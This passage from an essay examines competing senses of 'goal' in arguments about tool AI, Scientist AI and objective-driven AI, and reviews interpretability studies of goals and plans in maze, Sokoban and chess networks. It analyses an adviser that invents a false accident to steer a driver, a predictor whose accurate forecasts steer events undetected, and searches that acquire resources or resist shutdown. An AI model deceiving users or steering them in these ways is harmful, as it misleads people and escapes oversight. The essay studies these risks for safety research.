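Karnofsky rules out the loosest meaning of "goal". He grants that someone could fit a utility function to what Google Maps does, or to any other set of actions, but denies that the program has a utility "that it seeks to maximize". He needs this distinction because every policy maximises some utility function, as the triviality proof showed. Without the distinction, the second premise would be false of every system.

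On the representational account, the second premise is false of Karnofsky's own example, a route planner, because its stored destination has all four marks of an explicit goal, as the goal in STRIPS does. The destination represents an outcome and guides the choice of route, even if Karnofsky is right that it would be a category error to describe such a program as "wanting" something.

Robot B would also count as a tool under the representational account, even though it drives itself to cell 4 regardless of what the people around it prefer.

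### A screen in place of a motor

The dispositional account seems to fit the case for tool AI better. Suppose Robot A's engineer disconnects its motor and connects a screen that shows "right", "left" or "stay". The stored 4 still determines which move the screen shows. But unless someone carries the robot out of cell 1, it stays there and keeps showing "right". It represents a goal that it has no tendency to bring about, so it counts as a system without goals only on the dispositional account.

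However, people often follow advice. When a driver misses a turn or meets a closed road, Google Maps gives a new route to the same address. The app and a driver who follows its directions together reach the address from many starting points and despite many disturbances, so the pair is both plastic and persistent. If contributing to such a pair is enough for having a goal, Google Maps has one on the dispositional account too.

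The app seems harmless because it compensates for missed turns and closed roads, but not for a driver's reluctance. If a driver keeps ignoring its advice, it doesn't make up a reason to obey. Karnofsky's second premise should therefore be that a tool does not adjust its output to get its users to bring about an outcome. This is a claim about dispositions, and an experimenter could test it by changing how drivers respond to advice, keeping the roads the same, and checking whether the advice changes.

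Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, explains how an adviser could meet this condition. Suppose a driver's usual road takes 40 minutes, and a program can show one of three messages:

| Message | Chance that the driver follows it | Journey if followed | Average journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fastest route | 30% | 20 minutes | 34 minutes |
| A slower route that the driver likes | 90% | 25 minutes | 26.5 minutes |
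| The fastest route, with a false report of an accident on the usual road | 95% | 20 minutes | 21 minutes |

The last column allows for the chance that the driver ignores the message and takes the usual road. A program that chooses the message with the shortest average journey will invent the accident. A program that chooses the route that would be quickest *if the driver took it* will pick the 20-minute route, and inventing an accident won't improve its score. Drexler's general point is that the value of an outcome, given that a client acts on the advice, doesn't depend on how likely the client is to do so. Scoring routes this way removes the incentive to lie but doesn't penalise lying, since the honest and dishonest messages about the fastest route both score 20 minutes.

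Both programs have the goal of a short journey and can only display text, but one predicts what would happen if the driver took a certain route, and the other predicts what would happen if it displayed a certain message. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay pointed out that the prediction step in his pseudocode could be either kind of prediction. A program that ends with "report" can therefore still be manipulative.

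No programmer writes the prediction step in a neural network. If a company rewarded a network for whatever messages led to short journeys, it would be training the network on the last column of the table. Karnofsky's argument assumes that programmers can separate the calculation from what the system does with the result, and somebody would have to show that this is true of a trained network.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute had offered a different objection to AI that only answers questions. He argued that such an AI still needs goals to decide how to think, because good answers are a tiny fraction of its possible outputs. Karnofsky found this vague. A "goal" in Yudkowsky's sense is a standard that guides a calculation, and Google Maps has one too. Such a standard leads a program to deceive people only if deceiving them is a way to meet it.

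### Services with limited tasks

Drexler expects advanced AI to take the form of many services, such as translation and engineering design, and sees no need for a single general agent. He doesn't say that these services have no goals, only that their goals can be limited:

1. An AI has a reason to protect itself and acquire resources only if its goal is indefinite in scope and duration.
2. Practical tasks are limited in scope and duration, or can be.
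3. An AI of any level of intelligence can have a limited task as its goal.
4. Therefore, highly capable services need not protect themselves or acquire resources.

The third premise follows from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. Drexler's example is Google's translation system, which has no goal beyond translating the sentence it has been given. Making it more intelligent would not give it a broader goal.

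The word "goal" appears in the first and third premises, but a limited goal *entry* would not be enough to support the conclusion. Drexler himself recalls a remark by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky that a machine with the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess might turn all the resources it could get into chess-playing machinery. The machine's goal entry would contain nothing about resources. The conclusion requires a limit on how far the system goes in pursuing its goal.

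Drexler's remedy is for developers to penalise computing time, other resource use and side effects when they optimise a service. He expects this to remove planning that the task doesn't need. This is a prediction about the finished system's dispositions, and it would be wrong if a service built this way still went far beyond its task when it had the opportunity.

Drexler accepts that an economy of AI services would tend to preserve itself, improve its technology and gather resources. He calls these tendencies *tropisms*, a word biologists use for movements such as a plant's growth towards light. In his view, seeing them as signs of a "superintelligent will" would be like attributing a will to an ecosystem. He may be right that no single agent would plan these results. On the dispositional account, though, a tendency to secure resources despite interference is a goal. How hard it would be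 for people to stop this tendency depends on how well the system compensates for their attempts, whether or not any part of it represents the result. Drexler doesn't assume that such tendencies would be harmless, and he calls the unintended emergence of harmful agent-like behaviour a real concern.

### A search that helps itself

Bostrom was less confident that tools would stay passive. In passages from his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes, he imagines a programmer who writes down what counts as success and leaves the software to find a solution. His argument is roughly as follows:

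1. A tool versatile enough to replace a superintelligent agent may need an extremely powerful search.
2. Such a search may include planning how to search.
3. The plan may involve acquiring more computers or getting rid of people who might interrupt.
4. The software carries out its own plan for searching.
5. Therefore, the tool may behave like a dangerous agent, although nobody designed it to.

The fourth premise is an objection to Karnofsky's separation of calculating from acting. A user can decide whether to follow the program's answer, but only after the program has carried out the calculation.

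Bostrom's software starts with a goal representation, which the programmer wrote. Its plan to acquire computers would contain another, a subgoal like "robot has key" in STRIPS. But neither representation makes the software dangerous unless the software can act on the plan. Suppose a search has a 60 per cent chance of success on one computer and a 95 per cent chance on a hundred. If the program can only choose which possibilities to examine first, it will stay on one computer, however intelligent it is. If it can also rent computers, it may do so. The conclusion is therefore about dispositions, and it depends on which actions the program can take while searching.

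Karnofsky had answered a similar objection, that a tool might take dangerous actions to collect data. He replied that a tool works only with the data it already has, plus perhaps what it can collect by a few simple methods that programmers have approved as safe. If it needs more, it reports this and the reason. The same rule could apply to computing power. The rule would be easy to enforce in a program like STRIPS, which has a short list of operators, but much harder in a system that can write and run its own code.

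Bostrom concluded that if agent-like behaviour might emerge anyway, programmers would do better to design the system as an agent from the start, because they could then see more easily which criteria determine its output. He therefore thought that an explicit goal could make a system safer.

### Why tools may not stay tools

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by Gwern Branwen, argues that competition would favour agents even if tools were safe. The first reason is speed. Suppose a program takes ten minutes to analyse a trade, and a person takes another ten minutes to approve it. Making the program ten times faster only reduces the total from 20 minutes to 11. Removing the person then reduces it to one minute. As the program gets faster, the person accounts for a larger share of the delay.

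The second reason is that systems learn better when they can choose what to do. Suppose a program has to find the point on a line where the correct answer changes from "no" to "yes", to within a thousandth of the line's length. It needs on the order of 1,000 randomly chosen examples, but only about ten if it can choose each one to halve the remaining range. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, then went from a professional level to a superhuman one by playing against itself.

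Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool. An agent can choose to only communicate, so it can match the tool where other actions don't help and beat it where they do. This assumes the agent has had enough data to learn when to hold back.

The argument therefore has two premises, that agents outperform tools and that competition rewards performance, and concludes that agents will displace tools. Unlike Karnofsky's argument, it contains no claim about whether tools have goals, and it could be sound even if every tool were perfectly safe.

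It also uses "action" very broadly, to include a network's choice of which parts of an input to concentrate on and a training program's choice of the next example. Neither choice has to be directed at anything outside the calculation. The argument shows that developers have reasons to let systems make more choices, but a system that makes more choices doesn't necessarily tend to influence people. It will tend to do so only if something favours the system for its effects on them.

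Gwern gives an example of this. YouTube's recommendation system used to predict which video a viewer would watch next. Its developers then introduced a reinforcement-learning method that accounted for the later effects of recommendations. In a 2019 talk, the work's lead author called it the largest improvement from a single launch in two years and said it could lead users "toward a different state".

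Google Maps may be a less obvious example. Gwern assumes that Google constantly tests variations of Maps on its users and keeps the ones that increase usage, and therefore calls Maps a "secret agent". If that assumption is right, Maps tends to change in whatever way increases its use. On the representational account, the goal would be the address that the driver typed, while on the dispositional account, greater use of Maps would also be a goal, at least for the larger system that includes Google's testing.

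### A predictor with no stake in the result

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes it as a bet on architecture, in which an AI's growing abilities go into explanation and prediction instead of open-ended agency.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the proposal into a formal argument. Its main concern is *implicit agency*, meaning goal-directed behaviour that designers never specified and may be unable to detect from a system's outputs. A network could acquire it by imitating text written by people, who have goals, or through training that rewards answers for their effect on raters. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is developing the system, gives flattery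 as an example of what can go wrong when developers train an assistant to please.

The central component of Scientist AI is a *Predictor*, which estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data distinguish facts from claims. For example, the data would include the fact that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth, but the Predictor would have to estimate whether it does. A separate program around the Predictor, the *scaffold*, sends it questions and controls how the answers are used. The scaffold withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the probability of a specified harm by too much. Any goals that the system needs belong in the scaffold, where people can inspect them.

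Scientist AI can therefore contain explicit goals. Its designers want to prevent implicit ones in the Predictor, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Predictors that would cause serious harm are very rare among predictors with the same level of error, because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes.
2. Training never favours a predictor because of the effects of its predictions on the world.
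3. Without such a signal, training is unlikely to make dangerous predictors much more common.
4. Therefore, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

Bengio and colleagues express the conclusion as a limit:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of error before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. They argue that both numbers should be small, but don't measure either.

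The argument uses a dispositional sense of "goal". A predictor counts as dangerous if using it with the scaffold's safety check in place would raise the chance of harm above a set limit. This definition does not depend on the predictor's internal states, so the limit applies whether the harmful answers come from a hidden planning process or from ordinary errors.

### Steering by telling the truth

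An AI that only makes predictions can still steer events. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a point moves one step left or right at a time, and the published forecast affects where it goes. If the Predictor announces any chance of moving right between 25 and 75 per cent, that becomes the true chance. The table shows two sets of forecasts that it could announce:

| Position of the point | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
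|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that steer towards 2 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Forecasts that steer towards 0 | 75% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Each row works like Robot B's table, with forecasts in place of moves. Every forecast is accurate, so checking their accuracy would not reveal that the Predictor was steering.

Bengio and colleagues therefore define a property called *consequence-invariance*. If some possible futures are equally likely under the Predictor's initial assumptions, swapping them should not change its answers. In this example, left and right are mirror images around 0, so the forecasts for any position and its mirror image must add up to 100 per cent. The first row fails because the forecasts for −1 and 1 add up to 150 per cent. The second row passes, although it steers the point just as strongly.

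Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which affects any target that is its own mirror image. They also say that consequence-invariance is difficult to test from outside, and they expect a partly trained Predictor to violate it through ordinary errors. They therefore apply the requirement to the training process, which must treat predictors that differ only by such a swap the same way. But the definition itself still uses "the Predictor's input-output behavior" to specify what it means for a system to have no preference about the future.

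In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues explain that if the Predictor ignored its own influence, its forecasts would be systematically wrong, but if it took that influence into account, it might choose forecasts that made themselves come true. Their solution is to ask it what would happen if it gave one answer or another. If several answers would come true, the scaffold chooses between them by an explicit rule, such as preferring the one with the lowest risk of harm.

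The same overview counts a chess engine as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, whereas Karnofsky lists the chess program Rybka as a tool. The two classifications are based on different properties. Fornasiere and colleagues divide agency into affordances (the actions available to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. A chess engine that shows its best move to a player has a preference but very few affordances. Karnofsky makes a system safer mainly by removing affordances, while the Predictor's training is meant to prevent preferences. Removing affordances may not be enough, because a system that can only talk can still influence people, as in the example of the driver who hears about an invented accident.

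Scientist AI may become more than a predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a scaffold that might propose installing a software update, with the Predictor estimating the consequences. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Bengio now believes the Predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. According to Wiblin, critics doubt the approach would be as sound in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter.

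The guarantees in the 2026 paper do not cover agents built from the Predictor, deliberate misuse, or harm from honest mistakes. They also assume a method for separating facts from claims, but the paper only lists the requirements for that method. A scaffold that asked the Predictor about every possible action and carried out the best one would be the agent version of Karnofsky's program, and its goal could be bad even if the Predictor were honest.

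### An objective that designers write

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, treats explicit goals as a way to make AI safe. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he described a system that uses a learned model of the world to predict the results of its actions, scores those results with a cost function, and searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. Designers write part of the cost function, and the system can't change that part. In later talks, LeCun called this approach *objective-driven AI* and proposed adding guardrails, which are objectives the system must satisfy whatever its task.

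He argues that the system will be safe because it acts only in ways that satisfy its objectives, and designers can write objectives that rule out harm. Here "objective" has to mean a goal representation. The argument also requires a goal slot, because what the designers enter there has to control the whole system. A network that merely tended to behave well would not be enough, because its designers would have no entry to inspect or correct.

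But a goal representation alone doesn't make the system safe. Suppose the robot outside the locked study has a guardrail that requires the door frame to stay intact. If its learned model wrongly predicts that forcing the door won't damage the frame, the search will accept the plan and the robot will break the frame, even though the guardrail is still in place. Although the designers wrote the guardrail, training determined the predictions the system uses to judge which actions satisfy it.

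Two of the six arguments involve a goal representation. LeCun's requires one that controls the whole system. Bostrom's starts from the success criterion that a programmer writes, although its conclusion is about what the software might do. The arguments for tool AI all depend on some claim about what a system tends to do, and finding no goal representation in the system would not be enough to establish that claim.

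| Argument | Sense of "goal" that it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: a tool has no reason to deceive its users | Dispositional: adjusting output to get users to bring an outcome about | A system that only reports results but changes its advice to overcome users' reluctance |
| Drexler: services with limited tasks need not seek power | Dispositional: pursuing an outcome beyond the limits of the task | Services that keep acquiring resources or resisting shutdown after developers have optimised them for limited tasks |
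| Bostrom: a powerful search may act like an agent | Representational for the success criterion, dispositional for the danger | Proof that powerful searches can do their work without access to harmful actions |
| Gwern: competition turns tools into agents | Neither: the argument is about which systems people will choose | Tools that match agents in speed, cost and ability |
| Bengio and colleagues: training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor | Dispositional: giving answers that steer events towards harm | Training without feedback from consequences that still often produces predictors that steer |
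| LeCun: written objectives keep a system safe | Representational: an entry that controls every action | A system that causes harm while its own predictions satisfy every guardrail |

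## Do networks trained to play games represent their goals?

LeCun's argument requires the system to have a part that holds its objective and controls everything it does. Researchers have to look inside an ordinary network to find out whether training produced such a part. Games are a good place to start because researchers know exactly what counts as winning, can build levels in which two possible goals lead in different directions, and can replay a level after changing the network's activations.

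### Four things a network might represent

Suppose an engineer puts a battery charger in cell 4 of the corridor and trains a robot by giving it 10 points whenever it reaches the charger. Someone who later opened the robot's memory might find any of these entries and call it the robot's goal:

| What the entry represents | Example | What the robot does if someone changes the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Where an object is | "charger in cell 4" | If the entry now reads "cell 2", it goes to cell 2, where there is no charger |
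| A plan | "right, right, right, stop" | It makes different moves until it next makes a plan |
| An outcome as the one to be achieved | "reach the charger" | If the entry now reads "reach the door", it goes to the door, and its record of the charger's position stays correct |
| The training reward | "10 points for reaching the charger" | It pursues something else, provided that it chooses outcomes by their points |

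Only the third entry is straightforwardly a goal representation. A robot whose planning procedure always produced a route to the charger could have a map and a plan without that entry.

Researchers use two main methods to find out what a network represents. One is to train a *probe*, a small model that reads a particular piece of information from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network may not use it, as with a stored 4 that none of Robot B's rules uses.

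*Retargeting* means editing a representation of the goal, without changing the weights, and checking whether the network now pursues something else. If it does, that is stronger evidence, because it shows that the network uses the information to choose its actions. If the network also pursues the new target competently, the rest of its machinery must work with more than one value of the edited entry. But retargeting can't always distinguish the four entries, since changing either the first or the third would send the robot to another cell.

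### A mouse that follows a false cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a network that steers a mouse through mazes. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 10 points for reaching a piece of cheese. The network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. At each step it receives a picture of the maze and gives a probability for each of five actions.

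During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5-by-5 block of squares, so going to the cheese and going to the top-right corner earned almost the same reward. When the cheese is elsewhere, the two goals can require different routes. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse comes to a fork, with the cheese one way and the corner the other. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. A simple statistical model predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese with 82.4 per cent accuracy, using three distances between the fork, the cheese and the corner. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after allowing for the length of the walk.

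About halfway through, the network has 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid out like a map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, Mini and colleagues saw high activations wherever the cheese was. They tested these channels by replacing their activations with those from another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the mouse's choice mostly through the position of the cheese, although the 11 per cent suggests that they also carry a little other information.

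Mini and colleagues then raised one of the 32,768 activations at that stage of the network to 5.5. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well the edits worked, Mini and colleagues calculated how likely the mouse was to walk straight to a chosen square, using the geometric mean of the step probabilities so that long and short routes were comparable. For example, a two-step route with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6, the square root of their product. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, editing one channel gave an average score of 0.647 and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Part of each score comes from squares where the mouse would probably have gone anyway. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were hard to target, and putting real cheese on a square worked better than any edit. The network must therefore have other ways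 of tracking cheese that they didn't find.

### Where the cheese is, or what the mouse is after?

Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but the results fit at least as well with the channels representing where the cheese is. Someone who hears that their keys are in the kitchen will go there without any change in what they want. The false activation could work the same way, by marking cheese where there is none.

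Another of their experiments supports this reading. They subtracted the network's activations in a maze without cheese from its activations in the same maze with cheese, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made the mouse much less likely to head for cheese, but adding it had no effect. If the vector measured how strongly the network pursued cheese, adding it should have made the mouse more likely to head there. Adding it would change little if the vector only marks that cheese is present, because the maze already has cheese. Mini and colleagues report that subtracting the vector was often equivalent to stopping the network from detecting the cheese.

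The distinction between "cheese here" and "go here" matters even if the network uses the position of the cheese only to go there, as an advocate of the representational account could argue. The mouse often goes to the corner instead of the marked square, and it ignored cheese that the copied activations placed far from the corner, so something else in the network determines whether it pursues the cheese or the corner.

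*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines a later part of the same network, the last convolutional layer, where many channels amount to an instruction to go up, down, left or right. Following these instructions leads to the cheese when it is in the top-right block, but often leads to the top-right block even when the cheese is elsewhere. These channels represent moves rather than an outcome, much like the entries in Robot B's table.

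In a game with several objects, researchers can separate an object's position from its role as the target. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes a network with only five convolutional layers. The network has to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before it can reach a gem. In a cross-shaped maze with no locks, where it could have gone straight to the gem, it went for the blue key first 93 per cent of the time.

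In this network, the same channels were active for all four objects, but at different levels. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the network go for the green key first in 94 per cent of trials, and subtracting 5.8 made it go for the red key in 52 per cent. The objects stayed where they were and the network still found its way around the maze, so this looks much more like a change of target than the false cheese does.

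Adding a constant to the activations may instead make the network act as if it already had the blue key, without changing its order of priorities. Strongly negative activations mark the parts of the maze where the network still has something to collect, and they rise towards zero as it collects each object, so adding a constant imitates a later stage of the game, when the blue key has gone. This doesn't explain why subtracting a constant leads to the red key, and the thesis found no way to predict which offset would lead to which object.

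Setting the activations in three arms of the cross to zero, a value within their normal range, made the network take the fourth arm every time, whichever objects the other three contained. The activations seem to mark where the network still has something to do, but not what it has to do there.

A probe could also identify the current target with 99.3 per cent accuracy. But because the order is fixed, the current target is always the first remaining object in the sequence. The probe might have been detecting which objects were left, so its accuracy alone can't show that the network represents one of them as the target.

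Even a network that receives its goal as an input may pursue something slightly different. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes such a network, which turns both its goal and its possible positions into internal codes. When it started near the goal, with a short path available, it often headed first for a nearby region whose code resembled the goal's, and only then for the goal. An engineer could identify and change the goal input, but would still need to know which places the network encodes alike to predict where it would go.

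### Does the maze network represent its reward?

Alexander Turner, who proposed and supervised the maze study, thinks that the network does not work by representing a reward function and choosing actions to maximise it. Part of his argument is that many reward functions agree with the real one on every training maze. One of them gives 10 points for cheese in the top-right block and, in all other mazes, one point for standing in the bottom-left square. If training had given the network an arbitrary one of these functions, we would have no reason to expect it to go for cheese or the top-right corner in new mazes, because most of them reward neither.

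Turner instead expected training to strengthen whatever tendencies had usually come before a reward. Before seeing the results, he correctly predicted that the mouse would sometimes go for the cheese and sometimes for the top-right block. On Turner's view, the network is a collection of tendencies whose influence varies with the situation.

Critics replied that a policy can maximise a reward function without representing it internally. Robot B and the triviality proof both show this, but Turner's claim is about what the network contains. Turner and colleagues also sketched a utility function that might fit the mouse's behaviour. It assigns more value to squares nearer the top-right corner, adds a fixed bonus for the cheese, and discounts later value. They assumed that the mouse doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the game. They doubted that the function's predictions would be accurate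 in detail.

Turner is more cautious about the evidence from inside the network. Mini and colleagues found channels that track cheese and no stored reward function, but they examined only part of the network. The training method gives the network a second output, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The training program uses this estimate to adjust the weights, but the estimate doesn't select the mouse's moves. Langosco and colleagues had already found that it could disagree with the output that does. A network can therefore carry information about its reward without using it to choose actions.

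### Plans without a planner

The mouse can do fairly well by heading for a marked square, but Sokoban requires more foresight. The player pushes boxes onto target squares and can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error over 250 million moves. Its designers gave it a memory in the shape of the board, which it updates three times before each move, but no search procedure and no model of how the game works.

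Bush and colleagues trained one set of probes to predict the direction in which a box would next leave each square, if one ever did, and another set to predict how the player would next arrive there. Each probe used only the activations at one square, yet did far better than probes given the board itself. When the predictions from the activations were drawn as arrows, they formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In one level, the arrows first traced a short route that turned out to be blocked, then changed to a longer one that worked. When the experimenters made the network wait five steps before moving, the arrows became more accurate at predicting what it would do.

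They then built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the probes' pattern for "never" along the short route and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer they edited, the player took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of trials, and pushed a box along its long route in 56 to 81 per cent. Random patterns of similar size succeeded in at most 34 per cent. The network therefore represents a plan and acts on it.

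Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a very similar network on harder levels, and their results show how far reading and steering can diverge. Accuracy here is an F1 score, which takes account of both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100:

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy of the probe | Edits that changed the action as intended |
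|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box the player will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target the player will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The last probe comes closest to reading an outcome the network is working towards, but editing what it read had hardly any effect. This doesn't prove that the network lacks such a representation, because Taufeeque and colleagues edited only one square at a time, and they suggest that activations elsewhere on the board may have conflicted with the edit.

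When the researchers forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped intervening, it usually formed a better plan and followed that. Replacing a plan is therefore different from replacing a goal. The network still tended to get the boxes onto the targets after its plan was replaced, as the dispositional account would predict of a goal.

### How the plan grows

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism. The network stores its plan in 59 channels, most of which represent movement in one direction. High activation at a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Editing the channels produced a chosen move in 88.1 per cent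 of cases.

The network builds a plan in four overlapping steps:

1. It marks the squares next to boxes and targets.
2. It extends these marks a few squares at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet.
3. Where a path runs into a wall, a negative activation spreads back along the path and erases it.
4. Where two paths compete for the same box, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

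The network also has eight channels that mostly mark where the targets are, but in the channels that Taufeeque and colleagues could label, nothing separately represents "every box on a target" as the outcome to be achieved. That outcome seems to depend on the weights that make paths grow between boxes and targets. An engineer could make a planner such as STRIPS leave every box one square short of its target by editing its goal formula, whereas the Sokoban network would probably need new weights to do the same. However, Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 channels, so they may have missed a representation of the goal.

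Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that pursues a learned objective by internal reasoning, and argue that the activations along a path act as a learned estimate of the path's value. Unlike the training reward, this estimate doesn't include a penalty for each step. Training deducts 0.1 points per step, so a 10-step route to a target earns 0.4 points less than a 6-step route. The network usually takes the shorter route because the shorter path finishes growing first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer one. The preference for short routes is therefore a disposition that results from how the plan grows.

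The plan itself is easy enough to find that AI systems can now do much of the work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents the trained Sokoban network and the question Bush and colleagues asked, but not their results. Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 8.33 of the original paper's 11 main findings. They were better at reading plans from the network than at showing that the plans controlled it, and they missed that it plans both forwards and backwards. Other systems built on the same models recovered at most 19 per cent of the findings, so the agents were probably not just remembering the published paper.

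### Chess without search

Conventional chess programs look ahead by generating possible moves and replies and comparing the resulting positions. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to play without doing this. The network is a transformer, the type used in most language models, and has 270 million weights. The researchers took positions from 10 million human games and used Stockfish, a leading conventional program, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They trained the network to predict these estimates, which numbered about 15 billion. To play, a simple program uses the network to score each legal move and chooses the move with the highest score.

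The network reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games, which is grandmaster level, and solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles. Few of the puzzle positions had appeared in training, so memorization can't explain the puzzle score.

In this system, the network estimates how good each move is for winning, and the surrounding program plays to win by choosing the move with the highest score. If the program chose the lowest score instead, the same network would lead it to play some of the worst moves available. The system sometimes drew games it had almost won. Stockfish's estimates gave a forced checkmate in three moves and one in five moves the same score of 100 per cent, so the program did not favour the quicker win and could start on one winning line and then switch to another. It chose each move for its estimated chance of winning, without committing to one way of finishing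 the game. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by letting Stockfish choose the move when the top five moves all scored above 99 per cent.

Strong play without an external search doesn't show whether the network looks ahead internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigates this in a different network, Leela Chess Zero, which learned by playing against itself. Leela normally guides a search program, but the researchers studied only the part that proposes a move after processing the position once. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved but a weaker version did not.

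Their main method was *activation patching*, which replaces some activations with others to test what those activations contribute. They ran the network on a puzzle, but replaced its activations for one square with those from a slightly altered position. The square where the third move would end, after the player's first move and the opponent's reply, mattered far more than most. At one layer, patching this square was equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 per cent. For the most important of the unrelated squares, the average effect was equivalent to a cut from 50 to 37 per cent.

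They also found a connection that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting this one connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million like it, had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could read the third move with 92 per cent accuracy. These results are good evidence that Leela represents part of a plan and uses it, at least in puzzles that it solves. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

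*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the evidence of look-ahead to the fifth and seventh moves, although the evidence for the seventh was weak. Leela also appears to consider alternatives. When Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one good line of play, the network often switched to another.

### When the plan loses

A network can compute a winning plan and then play a different move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) identified Leela's top-ranked move after each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and found that the look-ahead still worked.

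Most of the forgotten solutions involved sacrificing a piece, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead. The later layers increasingly favoured safe positions. Sandmann and colleagues edited the activations at one late layer to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same edit led the network to solve 519 that it had previously missed and fail 129 that it had previously solved.

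Leela has a second output that predicts the result of the game. When Sandmann and colleagues compared its predictions for the positions after the two moves, it predicted a better result for the correct move in 97 per cent of forgotten puzzles. The training procedure would also have favoured the correct move. So the network could represent the winning line and could identify the better result when given the resulting positions, but it still chose the wrong move. Anyone who had found only the represented plan would have mispredicted the network's move.

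### Redirecting the search

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed using retargeting to make advanced AI safe. Wentworth thought training might produce a general-purpose search inside a network, a process that takes a description of an outcome and works out how to reach it. Developers would find this process and the network's own concept of what they wanted, such as "what the user intends", then make that concept the target of the search. They wouldn't have to define the concept from scratch or understand the rest of the network.

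The proposal needs a goal slot, because the search has to accept a new target and pursue it as competently as the old one. The game studies found parts of this arrangement, but none found all of it. In the maze, researchers could move the apparent position of the cheese, but the network still tended to head towards the corner, and nobody found a search to redirect. The Sokoban network has something close to a search, but its targets seem to be built into that search, and most of the successful edits changed the plan. In Leela, later layers could override the look-ahead, so even a perfect edit to the target might not determine the move.

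These networks are small, and most of them had only one kind of outcome to pursue. A goal that never changes can be built into the weights, so they had little need for a replaceable one. The network that collected keys had to change targets during each game, and it was the one researchers could redirect from one object to another by adding a constant. A system that has to pursue whatever outcome its user describes would have much more use for a replaceable goal.

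## Where is the goal of a language-model agent?

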